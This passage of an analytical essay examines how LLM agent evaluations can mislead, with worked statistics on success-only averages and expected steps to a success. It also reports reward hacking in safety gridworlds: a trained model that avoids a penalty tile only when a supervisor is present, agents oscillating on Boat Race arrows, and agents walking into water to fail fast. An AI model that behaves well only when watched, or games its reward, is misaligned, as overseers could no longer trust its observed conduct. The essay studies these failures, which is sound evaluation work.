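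An evaluator who counted only steps would think the drowned agents were very quick. The score could also mislead, because their −3 is much better than the −50 of an agent that spent the whole episode looking for the goal. The failure is obvious only if the evaluator also looks at the success rate.

Training on Absent Supervisor seems to have produced a clearer case of gaming. The 14-billion-parameter model reached roughly 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward before the researchers stopped the run, which had not yet converged. The gap is about 15 points, as it was for the untrained GPT-5-mini. But an agent that crosses the tile every time loses 30 points in half its episodes, so it can't average more than 35. To reach 40, the trained model must often have gone round the tile when the supervisor was present, while still crossing it when the supervisor was absent. Taken together,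 the two rewards distinguish an agent that always crosses the tile from one that behaves well only under supervision, which the gap alone can't do.

### Going round the track in Boat Race

Observed and hidden reward differ most sharply in Boat Race. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. An agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point with every step. The designer wants the agent to complete clockwise laps, so the hidden reward is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves.

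A lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow squares, which earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points. An agent can also step onto one arrow square and back off repeatedly. Each pair of moves earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point, so eight steps earn the same observed reward of 4 points, but the hidden reward is zero because the moves cancel out. Leike and colleagues found in 2017 that agents trained on the observed reward learned to go back and forth.

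Over 50 steps, either strategy earns about 25 points of observed reward. The first two rows below follow from the rules, and the others are Çağatan and Zhao's results.

| Agent | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completes laps throughout | 50 | 25 |
| Goes back and forth throughout | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |
| Trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models | about 0 | about 22 |
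| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 | −18.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |

The Thinking model and the trained models differ by about two points in observed reward, even though the Thinking model went round the track almost every time and the trained models made no progress around it. An evaluator would need the hidden reward or a record of the moves to notice this difference in behavior.

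The table also shows that a low hidden reward isn't always a sign of reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao call the Instruct model's −9.06 a clear exploit, but the model was probably wandering. It entered an arrow square in the right direction only about ten times in 50 steps, and its observed reward was −19.94, whereas a model exploiting the arrows would have had one near 25. GPT-5-mini is a harder case. In one episode it stepped on and off the same arrow square from step 36 onwards, even after noting that it had been oscillating. That looks like an exploit, but the model may have been stuck, since it wasn't shown the points it was earning and its average of 9.43 is far below what the loop would have earned over a full episode.

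Çağatan and Zhao ran the test in the last row to check whether hidden rewards were low because the models didn't know the task. Telling the Instruct model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96, but the Thinking model had reached 48.42 without being told. They conclude that the missing instruction is not the main problem, since a capable model can infer the task from the grid.

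An instruction stating the goal closed 31 of the 57 points between the Instruct and Thinking models, which suggests that the missing goal explains slightly more than half of the gap. The other 26 points can't be due to a missing goal, so they probably reflect how well each model keeps track of its position and direction. Without the goal, the Instruct model did no better when the researchers gave it the same generation limit as the Thinking model, so the gap isn't due to a difference in how much each model could write.

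It is also unclear whether the Thinking model inferred that someone wanted laps. The arrows point clockwise, so an agent that only follows them will complete laps. The tasks have been public since 2017, so the model may also have seen this track in training, even though the prompt didn't describe it. Testing the model on a grid with no arrows, or with conflicting arrows, would help to show whether it inferred the goal.

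Gallego defines a safety gap as observed reward minus hidden reward and treats zero as full alignment. This measure is no help in Boat Race because the two rewards are on different scales. In his 20-step version, a perfect agent gets 10 points of observed reward and 20 of hidden reward, a gap of −10. He also reports that Claude switched to going round the wrong way when it reflected on its reward with no danger warnings, and he describes this as reward hacking. Its median observed reward fell from 10 to −5, even though the prompt had stated the rules and asked it to maximise reward. An agent that was successfully pursuing observed reward would not have made that change.

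### Several rewards at once

If the trouble comes from adding unlike things together, agents might do better with separate rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tried this in *BioBlue* with two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each model for ten episodes of 100 steps on each of several simple tasks. At every step, the agent saw its full history and a separate reward for each objective, with no total.

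In one task, the agent has to keep two levels, A and B, close to a target of 100. It chooses how much to add to each, and random changes push both levels up or down. Adding a unit earns 1 point. Once a level is more than 10 units from its target, the agent loses 10 points per unit of distance at every step. When a level is too high, the agent therefore does best to add nothing and wait. Both models could do this when they had only one level to manage.

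With two levels to regulate, the models often succeeded for a while and then failed. In one episode, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets at first, then began to overshoot on B. From step 31 it added 15 units to B, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it continued this way, with a few interruptions, to the end. On step 99 it added 325 units, which left B nearly 11,000 above its target. By the task's formula, it was gaining 325 points for consumption and losing more than 100,000 for the overshoot. It could still regulate a level, since it held A within 6 units of its target in the last few steps.

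In another task, the agent divides up to 10 units between two objectives, A and B, at each step. Each unit earns less as that objective's total grows, and the agent is penalized if the two totals drift apart. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku had totals of 149 and 151 after seven steps, with no penalty. From step 11 it put all 10 units into A at every step, and it finished with 1,076 for A and 154 for B. On the last step, those 10 units earned about 0.9 points, and the imbalance penalty was 460. Putting them into B would have earned about 6.3 points and reduced the penalty.

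Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations for why the agent settled on A, including a learned tendency to maximise under uncertainty and a tendency to continue the pattern of recent answers, so its choices don't establish that it had come to care only about A. The answers favour the second explanation, because in two episodes they look like a model completing a series of numbers. Before it settled on A, Haiku divided its units 5–5, 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1, and after two more rounds of 9–1 it reached 10–0. In another episode, GPT-4o mini did the reverse, counting from 5–5 down to 0–10 and then repeating 0–10 until the end, even though its prompt included a hint that balance was beneficial.

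The hint improved performance overall, but failures continued. The paper presents selected episodes and no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how common they were, and neither model is close to current ones. Tests with short episodes can miss these failures because they can start late. In another run of the two-level task, GPT-4o mini had both levels within 10 units of target at step 41. It began to overshoot on the next step, and by step 100 level B was 227 units too high.

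## Averages over successful episodes

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested five models on their grid game: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3. Each model played 50 episodes at each of three grid sizes, 6×6, 8×8 and 10×10 squares. Their suggestion that some models inferred unstated objectives rests mainly on GPT-5 mini. In the episodes it won, GPT-5 mini took fewer steps than any other model at every grid size, and it had the best scores on the smallest and largest grids. But it lost 107 of its 150 episodes, and the averages exclude those.

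### Two agents that take the same routes

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents on the same 50 maps, with a limit of 200 steps per map. Finishing takes at least 20 steps on 25 of the maps and at least 60 on the other 25. Agent A solves 20 of the short maps and 10 of the long ones. Agent B solves the same 20 short maps but only 2 of those 10 long ones. Both agents use the minimum number of steps on every map they solve.

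Their success-only averages are

$$\text{A: } \frac{20 \times 20 + 10 \times 60}{30} = 33.3 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{20 \times 20 + 2 \times 60}{22} = 23.6$$

Agents A and B took exactly the same number of steps on the 22 maps that both solved. Agent B's average over successful episodes is 29% lower only because Agent A also solved eight long maps that Agent B did not. Agent A could match Agent B's average by failing on those eight maps. This is a selection effect, a difference between averages that arises because they cover different sets of episodes.

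A selection effect can arise only if agents succeed on different episodes and the episodes differ in length. Both are probably true of the grid game. Among the four stronger models (all except Qwen3), success rates ranged from 22% to 50%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also fitted a simple statistical model for each agent to predict wins and losses from features of the map, and a longer distance between the agent and the door tended to go with losing. The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, so much else affects the outcome. Still, maps with a distant door take more steps and drop out of the average more often.

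Selection can happen even on a single map. In the grid game, hazards can spread at every step, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent's moves become less reliable after 100 steps, so an attempt gets harder the longer it lasts. If one agent tried one map ten times, its quick attempts would be more likely to succeed, and its successes would on average take fewer steps than its typical attempt.

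Other kinds of task show signs of the same pattern. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions using software tools. They define efficiency as the share of gathered information that the agent needed for its answer, and they score it only when the answer is correct. They also found that longer, less efficient runs were more likely to end in a wrong answer, so their efficiency scores leave out many of the longest runs.

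On this measure Qwen-72B scored 0.94 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.93, and Kim and colleagues conclude that Qwen is more efficient. Both models answered a little over half the questions correctly, though not necessarily the same ones. The difference between their efficiency scores is also smaller than the variation among the four language models that did the scoring, whose scores for GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. Mistral-7B has no efficiency score because it never answered correctly.

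### The penalties of failed episodes

An average score over successful episodes leaves out all penalties from episodes the agent fails. On the 6×6 grid, GPT-5 mini had the best average score, 6.4 over 17 successful episodes, while GPT-5.2 averaged 5.5 over 24. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give no average score for the failed episodes, of which GPT-5 mini had 33 and GPT-5.2 had 26.

Suppose that failed episodes had the same average score, $S$, for both models. The averages over all 50 episodes would then be

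$$\text{GPT-5 mini: } \frac{17 \times 6.4 + 33S}{50} \qquad \text{GPT-5.2: } \frac{24 \times 5.5 + 26S}{50}$$

GPT-5.2 comes out ahead if $S$ is below about 3.3. $S$ was almost certainly below that, because a failed episode lasts until the step limit and the agent can lose points throughout. Long episodes scored badly even when the agent succeeded. GPT-5.2's successes on the 10×10 grid took 85 steps on average and scored −28.3, and the only success by Qwen3, the weakest model, took 110 steps and scored −98.

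GPT-5 mini's lead on the 10×10 grid is harder to overturn. It averaged −2.2 over 15 successes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged −22.3 over 19. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro would overtake it only if failed episodes scored below about −98. That could well have happened over 200 steps, but it is less certain here.

GPT-5 mini may also have avoided penalties in the episodes it lost, in which case $S$ would differ between the models. A lack of penalties in those episodes would be better evidence of penalty avoidance than the published averages, since an agent has many more chances to touch a hazard in 200 steps than in 23.

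### Averaging over every episode

The obvious remedy, counting failed episodes too, would at least penalise failure in the grid game, where an agent that fails always uses up all its steps. In most other tasks, though, an agent can fail early, which lowers its average step count.

Suppose Agent B gives up after 5 steps on each of the 28 maps it can't solve, while Agent A keeps trying until the limit. Over all 50 maps, Agent A averages 100 steps and Agent B averages 13.2, which is fewer than the easiest map requires.

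*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports average call counts for simulated household robots. The agent receives an instruction, such as finding and cleaning the dirty dishes, and has a limit of 24 to 48 calls to skills such as searching a room or picking something up. It succeeds only if the house is in the right state and the agent has declared itself finished. In one simulator, RoboBrain2.5-8B averaged 10.08 calls over all its episodes and succeeded in 5.8% of them, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 20.68 calls and succeeded in 21.1%. Wei and colleagues warn that a low count can result from early failure, and they do not mark lower counts as better.

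The direction of the error depends on how an agent fails. Six open-source models stopped too soon in 47.7% of their failed episodes and ran out of calls in 30.7%. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, ran out of calls in 58.6% of its failed episodes. Failed episodes therefore tend to lower the average for an agent that stops too soon and raise it for one that runs out of calls.

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) treat the average less cautiously in *PABU*, where they trained an agent to track its own progress and compared it with others in eight text environments. They average episode length over successes and failures, describe the result as the expected number of steps required to complete a task, and mark lower as better. On the word-guessing game Wordle, they list AgentLM-7B at 2.0 steps and GPT-4-Turbo at 4.0. AgentLM-7B solved 4% of its games and GPT-4-Turbo solved 88%, so AgentLM-7B's average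 comes mostly from failed games and does not measure how many steps it needs to solve one.

### Maps that both agents solved

If both agents played the same maps, the simplest fair comparison uses only the maps that both solved. This removes the difference between Agents A and B, which each average 23.6 steps on the 22 maps they both solved.

This comparison is narrower than the original averages because it covers only maps that the weaker agent can solve. It doesn't measure how Agent A does on the long maps that only Agent A can solve. In a game with random events, both agents may also have solved a map partly through luck. Several attempts per map would show how much of a difference is due to luck.

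Sometimes an evaluator knows the length of each successful episode but not which map it was on. The evaluator can still bound Agent A's average on the maps both agents solved by assuming that Agent A solves every map that Agent B solves. Then 22 of Agent A's 30 successes are on maps that Agent B also solved. If these are its 22 shortest successes, Agent A's average on those maps is 23.6, and if they are its 22 longest, the average is 38.2. Agent B's average of 23.6 is at the bottom of this range, so the data are compatible with no difference between the agents on those maps. Economists call these Lee bounds and use them, for example, to compare the wages of two groups when only people with jobs have a wage.

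Pezeshkpour and Hruschka published only averages for the grid game, but these allow a rough check of whether selection could explain GPT-5 mini's lead. On the 6×6 grid, GPT-5 mini's 17 successes took about 394 steps in total, and GPT-5.2's 24 took about 842. Suppose GPT-5.2 also solved GPT-5 mini's 17 maps in the same number of steps. Its other seven successes would then have taken about 448 steps, or 64 each, and selection would explain all of GPT-5 mini's lower average.

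The table repeats this calculation for the other models and grids.

| Compared with GPT-5 mini | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7 extra successes, 64 steps each | 9 extra, 75 steps | fewer successes than GPT-5 mini |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 extra, 85 steps | 3 extra, 58 steps | 4 extra, 192 steps |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 extra, 49 steps | 10 extra, 80 steps | 1 extra, 218 steps |

On the two smaller grids, the extra successes would need to be about one and a half to two times as long as each model's average success, which is quite plausible if they came from harder maps. On the 10×10 grid, Gemini 3 Pro's four extra successes would all have to end close to a 200-step limit, and Gemini 3 Flash's one extra success would have to exceed it. On that grid, GPT-5.2 won fewer episodes than GPT-5 mini and took twice as many steps in the ones it won.

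So selection of this kind could explain GPT-5 mini's low step counts on the smaller grids but probably not on the largest. The calculation assumes that the other models solved every map that GPT-5 mini solved. But because no model won more than half of its episodes, two models could have solved entirely different maps, in which case their averages would hardly be comparable.

### Success within a number of steps

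Another approach is to choose a number of steps, $b$, and ask what share of all episodes the agent completes within it:

$$C(b) = \frac{\text{episodes that succeed in at most } b \text{ steps}}{\text{all episodes}}$$

An evaluator can plot this share for every $b$ up to the limit. A failed episode counts against the agent at every value of $b$, however early it ended, so giving up can't improve the curve. The curves for Agent A and Agent B both rise to 40% at 20 steps. At 60 steps, Agent A's rises to 60% and Agent B's to 44%, and both stay flat after that, so Agent B is never ahead.

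The curve also gives the median number of steps without any guess about how long the unfinished episodes would have taken. Agent A's median is 60 steps, where its curve passes 50%. Agent B's curve never reaches 50%, so we know only that its median exceeds 200 steps. But a single unfinished episode leaves the mean without an upper bound.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, use curves of this kind for robot agents in five simulated tabletop settings. In one setting, the agent releases balloons tied to a box so that the box settles at a certain height. If a balloon bursts on the ceiling, the episode ends at once. Liang and colleagues point out that failed runs can end early, so the curves are more informative than average steps. In every setting, their own agent, also called EMPIRIC, solved 60% of runs in fewer steps than any baseline that reached 60%. Each agent had only five runs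 per setting, so the 60% mark is the third success.

The curve's value at 50 steps may differ from the agent's success rate when it is given only 50 steps. An agent told it has 200 steps may spend the first 20 looking around, but it might set off sooner if told it has only 50. The curve also doesn't account for penalties, although an evaluator could plot success against points lost in the same way.

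### Expected steps to a success

Evaluators often want a single number that accounts for failures. A natural choice is the expected steps to a success, which is the average number of steps taken until one episode succeeds, including the steps in failed attempts.

Let $p$ be the success rate, $m$ the mean length of a successful episode and $F$ the mean length of a failed one, and let $T$ be the expected steps to a success. With probability $p$, the first attempt succeeds and takes $m$ steps on average. With probability $1-p$ it fails, which uses up $F$ steps and leaves the agent where it began, with $T$ steps still to go on average. Therefore

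$$T = p\,m + (1-p)(F + T)$$

and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = m + \frac{1-p}{p}\,F$$

The fraction is the average number of failures before the first success. At a success rate of 50% there is one failure per success, and at 10% there are nine. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms call the same formula expected running time.

If every failure lasts 200 steps, Agent A needs about 167 steps per success and Agent B needs about 278. The formula equals the average length of all episodes, $p\,m + (1-p)F$, divided by the success rate. Dividing a published average that mixes successes with failures by the success rate therefore gives the steps per success. In Wordle, AgentLM-7B's average of 2.0 steps becomes 50 steps per solved game, and GPT-4-Turbo's 4.0 becomes 4.5.

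The correction can also strengthen a reported result. Jiang and colleagues report that their agent took 9.5 steps per episode, 27% fewer than the 13.0 taken by the earlier agent they compare it with. Their agent also succeeded in 81.0% of episodes, against 60.8% for the earlier one, so it took about 45% fewer steps per success (11.7 against 21.4).

The last column of this table is the average number of calls that Wei and colleagues report for one of their simulators, divided by the success rate. The "harness" is their software that helps a model remember what it saw and check its own actions. In the household tasks, dividing by the success rate nearly reverses the ranking.

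| Agent | Success rate | Average calls, all episodes | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 5.8% | 10.08 | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.9% | 20.06 | 291 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.1% | 20.68 | 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with harness | 32.2% | 22.94 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% | 23.07 | 66 |

GPT-6 Astra makes the most calls per episode but the fewest per success. Its figure for calls per success is, if anything, slightly too high, because the count includes answers to questions that come up during the task, and an agent that gets further has more questions to answer.

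The two weakest agents succeed about equally often, but RoboBrain needs far fewer calls per success because its episodes are half as long. If the only aim is to complete any one task in the fewest calls, quitting early and starting another task can be efficient. Similarly, Agent B would need only 30 steps per success if it quit after 5 steps on each map it couldn't solve, while Agent A would still need 167.

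That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This is reasonable if the evaluator draws a new random map after each failure. But if the agent has to solve one particular map and fails on it in the same way every time, more attempts won't help. The formula also counts only steps, so it assumes that a failed attempt does no other harm. This is false if, for example, a robot drops the dishes and can't simply start again.

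### The grid game recalculated

In the grid game, $F$ equals the step limit. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give 200 steps as an example of the limit, and the table below assumes this limit for every episode. The mean steps and success rates come from their paper.

| Grid | Model | Successes out of 50 | Mean steps in successes | Expected steps to a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | GPT-5 mini | 17 | 23.2 | 411 |
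| 6×6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 30.8 | 247 |
| 6×6 | GPT-5.2 | 24 | 35.1 | 252 |
| 6×6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 25 | 43.1 | 243 |
| 6×6 | Qwen3 | 1 | 110.0 | 9,910 |
| 8×8 | GPT-5 mini | 11 | 31.9 | 741 |
| 8×8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 37.4 | 552 |
| 8×8 | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 51.1 | 351 |
| 8×8 | Gemini 3 Flash | 21 | 54.6 | 331 |
| 10×10 | GPT-5 mini | 15 | 41.7 | 508 |
| 10×10 | Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 52.7 | 478 |
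| 10×10 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 73.4 | 400 |
| 10×10 | GPT-5.2 | 13 | 85.2 | 654 |

Qwen3 won no episodes on the two larger grids, so it has no finite value there.

On the 6×6 grid, GPT-5 mini goes from the fewest steps to the most among the four stronger models. On the 8×8 grid, the order reverses completely. On the 10×10 grid, GPT-5 mini is third, behind both Gemini models and ahead of GPT-5.2.

GPT-5 mini's rank does not depend on the limit being exactly 200 steps. It uses the most steps of the four on the 6×6 grid for any limit above about 21, and on the 8×8 grid for any limit above about 11. On the 10×10 grid it is third for any limit above about 53. Qwen3 won an episode in 110 steps, so the limit on the 6×6 grid must have been at least 110.

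The order is so stable because failed episodes account for nearly all of the steps. Of GPT-5 mini's 411 steps on the 6×6 grid, 388 come from failed episodes. When the limit is long and success rates are low, expected steps to a success depend mostly on the success rate, so they add little for a reader who already knows that GPT-5 mini won 17 episodes and Gemini 3 Pro won 25. They do correct the impression that GPT-5 mini gets out of the grid in few steps.

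These figures don't show that GPT-5 mini wasn't trying to save steps. An agent that tries so hard to save steps that it skips the checks it needs and gets lost would have a low step count when it succeeds, a low success rate and a high expected number of steps per success. An agent that doesn't try to save steps and can only solve easy maps would have the same three numbers. The recalculation can't distinguish between these agents because it only measures steps per success.

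### What 50 episodes can establish

The calculations so far have treated the published success rates and averages as exact. They come from 50 episodes per model and grid, and the step and score averages of the four stronger models are based on 11 to 25 successful episodes. Qwen3's average of 110 steps comes from a single episode.

A confidence interval shows roughly how far a success rate measured over 50 episodes may be from the true rate. GPT-5 mini succeeded in 17 episodes on the 6×6 grid, which gives a 95% interval (by Wilson's method) of 22% to 48%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 25, which gives 37% to 63%. The observed difference is 16 percentage points, but its interval runs from about −3 to +35, so chance could account for it.

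Uncertainty in the success rate $p$ makes the expected steps uncertain too, especially when $p$ is small. With mean lengths held fixed, varying the success rate across its interval puts GPT-5 mini's 411 expected steps between about 240 and 715, and Gemini 3 Pro's 243 between about 160 and 390. GPT-5 mini's last place on that grid is therefore only a best guess. Over all three grids, GPT-5 mini won 43 of 150 episodes and Gemini 3 Flash won 61, a difference of 12 percentage points with an interval from about 1 to 23. This is somewhat better evidence that GPT-5 mini succeeds less often, but these two models were chosen for comparison after the results showed they were the weakest and strongest of the four.

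The step counts are harder to judge because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report how much they vary between episodes. On the 6×6 grid, GPT-5 mini's successful episodes were 11.9 steps shorter on average than GPT-5.2's. With 17 and 24 successes, that gap could be due to chance if the standard deviation (a measure of the spread of individual episodes) is more than about 19 steps, which would not be surprising in a game with so much luck. On the 10×10 grid, where the gap is 43.5 steps, the standard deviation would have to be more than about 59.

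If both agents play the same maps, a paired test can detect smaller differences between them with the same number of episodes. The test uses only the maps that one agent solved and the other failed, because the rest don't favour either agent. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any such map.

On the 6×6 grid, Gemini 3 Pro had 25 successes and GPT-5 mini had 17. Whether chance could plausibly explain this difference depends on how many maps both models solved. If Gemini 3 Pro solved all 17 of GPT-5 mini's maps and 8 more, then all 8 maps solved by only one model favour Gemini 3 Pro, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If both models solved only 9 of the same maps, then Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 16 and GPT-5 mini alone solved 8. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The published totals are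 consistent with either case. A list of wins and losses by map would show the actual overlap and allow step counts to be compared on shared maps.

An evaluator who runs two agents on different random maps needs about 150 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 34% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 episodes per agent, the chance is only a little over a third. If the agents share maps, about 47 episodes each would be enough if the better agent solved every map that the weaker one did, but about 150 would still be needed if their successes were unrelated. Sharing maps therefore reduces the number of episodes needed only when the agents tend to fail on the same maps.

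Detecting a difference in step counts takes similar effort, because the averages include only successful episodes. If the standard deviation is 20 steps, an evaluator would need about 45 successes from each agent to detect a gap of 11.9 steps with the same reliability. At a success rate of 34%, GPT-5 mini would have to play about 130 episodes to produce 45 successes.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one disturbance at a time, with all the others switched off, and ran five episodes at each setting. They report, for example, that moderate observation noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and that GPT-5.2 won nearly every episode when the game moved it to a fixed landing tile every 10 steps. They offer explanations for several such rises and falls in performance.

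With five episodes, though, the success rate can only change in increments of 20 percentage points. An agent with a 50% chance of success at every setting would score 20% or lower, or 80% or higher, at more than a third of the points in a sweep. Even a difference at least as extreme as five wins versus two would occur about one time in six if the setting had no effect (p ≈ 0.17 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 60% with the same reliability as before would take nearly 100 episodes per setting.

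Liang and colleagues also had five runs per agent in each setting, but they pooled the five settings for their main comparison. EMPIRIC succeeded in all 25 runs, compared with 14 to 16 for the baselines, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Pooling is less useful for the sweeps in the grid game, which are meant to compare settings.

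## Other reasons an agent may look economical

One agent may take fewer steps than another even when both play the same maps and the evaluator counts failures as well as successes. It may have inferred that the evaluator wanted few steps, or it may instead have followed a hint in the prompt, kept up a habit from training, stopped exploring too soon or given up on part of the task. None of these other explanations requires the agent to infer an unstated objective from the task, although the hint is a debatable case.

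### Cues in the prompt

A prompt can encourage an agent to economize without containing an instruction to do so. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, the sentence "Actions have costs" and the displayed score may have had this effect. People mostly mention costs and scores when somebody cares about them, and a language model has learned from what people write.

Such cues are easy to miss because they can appear outside the task description. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to improve over repeated attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt at a household chore, the model receives a separate prompt to look for "mistakes or inefficiencies" and write a concise new plan. If the agent takes a shorter route on its next attempt, it is roughly following that prompt. An evaluator who had read only the chore's description might think the agent had discovered the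 value of efficiency by itself.

This can still reasonably be called inference. An agent told only that "actions have costs" has to work out that somebody wants those costs to be low and that this matters enough to change its plans. Similarly, a dinner guest who hears that the last train leaves at eleven and gets up to find a coat has inferred something, though nobody asked the guest to leave. Inference also needs evidence, and an agent with no cues could only guess what the evaluator was measuring.

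The objection is that the interesting claim was about an objective nobody had communicated, and here the designer communicated it indirectly. The agent also may not have reasoned about resource use at all. Words like "cost" and "energy" may have appeared in its training data mostly next to frugal behaviour, so that it acts frugally after reading them without tracking which actions use the most resources.

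Part of this disagreement is about what counts as inference, but part can be tested. An agent that understood the grid game's hint would take fewer of the actions that use energy, such as scanning, but would still scan when the information was worth the energy. An agent that was only reacting to frugal language would probably cut back on all actions. Counting each kind of action separately could distinguish the two, which a total step count can't do.

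Cues in the prompt are a poor explanation if the agent remains economical after the evaluator removes them. They also can't fully explain differences between models given the same prompt. In the grid game, GPT-5 mini took fewer steps in its successful episodes than the other models did, so either it responded more strongly to the same words or something else accounts for the gap.

### Habits from training

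Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely. The program often deducts some of the reward for long or invalid answers. The deduction ends with training, but the behaviour it encouraged may remain.

Yang and colleagues publish their reward in enough detail to show how this works. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on household chores, online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 10, and there is a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions. There is also a length penalty:

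$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0, & L < \frac{1}{2}L_{\max} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L - \frac{1}{2}L_{\max}}{L_{\max} - \frac{1}{2}L_{\max}}, & \frac{1}{2}L_{\max} \le L < L_{\max} \\[4pt] 1, & L \ge L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the model's response and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length allowed, which is 4,096 tokens in Sokoban. The penalty has a weight of 1 in Sokoban and 2 in the two competitive games. A Sokoban response of 3,072 tokens therefore has a penalty of

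$$\frac{3072 - 2048}{4096 - 2048} = 0.5,$$

the same as for an invalid action. An agent that solves the puzzle with one such response and one invalid action ends up with 9 points instead of 10. This is a small loss beside the 20 points between success and failure. But the training method compares attempts with one another, so when all of them succeed, small penalties can decide which ones training reinforces.

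However, this length penalty applies to text, not steps. Two responses of 2,000 tokens each incur no penalty, while a single response of 4,000 tokens incurs one of about 0.95. An agent could reduce the penalty by thinking less before each move, or by spreading its thinking over more moves, which would raise its step count. A developer's use of a length penalty therefore does not by itself explain why an agent takes few steps.

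Some developers do penalise actions. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to plan the synthesis of chemicals, deducts 0.02 for every call to its chemistry model after the twentieth, up to a maximum of 0.3. Others favour economy only among successful attempts. *DEPO* (2025) trains agents to take fewer steps and write less at each one, and *CRISP* (2026) penalises search steps that contribute nothing to a correct answer. This restriction prevents the problem seen in Island Navigation, where training rewarded small models for failing quickly by walking into the water.

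A developer can also discourage extra steps without including a penalty. In many training methods, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Yang and colleagues multiply it by 0.95 for each step of delay, so the first action gets credit for $10 \times 0.95^2 \approx 9.0$ points if success comes on the third step and about 7.4 if it comes on the seventh, leaving aside any effect on later episodes.

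*ProCredit* (2026) calls this a length tax, because an extra turn reduces the credit by the same proportion whether the agent uses it for a careful check or a pointless one. In its experiments, models trained with this discount took fewer turns. They did about as well as before on easy tasks, where there was little to cut, but succeeded less often on medium and hard ones. An evaluator who tested such a model only on easy tasks would see the low step count but not the lower success rate on harder tasks.

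Training can also shorten episodes by removing wasted steps. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalised an agent whenever an action produced an observation the agent had already seen in the episode. The penalty for each repeat was one-fortieth of the reward for success. In the simulated household ALFWorld, the agent's episodes averaged 22.0 steps, compared with 32.3 for an agent the researchers trained with an earlier method. In the simulated shop WebShop, the averages were 5.2 and 5.5.

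Their agent also failed less often in ALFWorld, which could have lowered its average step count. But even if every failure lasted the full 50 steps, its successful episodes would have averaged about 21 steps, compared with 30 for the other agent, so most of the difference remains. The share of repetitive steps fell from 45% to 12%. The two agents also differed in training method, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

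An agent may learn to take fewer turns even without a penalty for repetition. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a research agent went from about 30 turns per attempt to about 24 during training, with no penalty for length or repetition. Early in training, the agent often repeated actions until it ran out of room, and the ordinary reward for correct answers was enough to discourage this. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) penalised invalid actions during training, and 13.3% of runs used all six permitted actions, compared with 21.2% without the penalty.

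Training only on successful attempts might also make episodes shorter, since successes are often shorter than failures. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, trained agents this way on computer and phone tasks. They report an average of about 15 turns for one batch of attempts, but not whether episodes became shorter. Their method gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, however long the attempt is.

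A habit of brevity differs from sensitivity to a task's penalties. Suppose a game has no penalty for moving but deducts 5 points for each scan. An agent with a habit of brevity would try to keep both moves and scans low, while an agent sensitive to the penalties would walk over to look at a square instead of scanning it, and would therefore take more steps. If an agent takes extra steps whenever doing so reduces its total penalty, a general habit of brevity is a poor explanation for its behavior.

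Training can also make an agent sensitive to limits and penalties. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LCPO, which trains a model to keep to the length specified in the prompt. A model trained this way on many kinds of limits and penalties might respond sensibly to one it had never seen. Its economy would then come from training and still depend on the task.

### Too little exploration

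An agent that stops exploring can look economical by accident. Consider a junction of four 5-step corridors, with a key at the end of one. An agent that keeps searching until it finds the key takes 20 steps on average. Another agent tries two corridors and then walks back and forth between them until the step limit. It finds the key half the time, after 5 or 15 steps, so its successful episodes average 10. If only successful episodes are counted, it looks twice as efficient as the first agent, though it did nothing to save steps.

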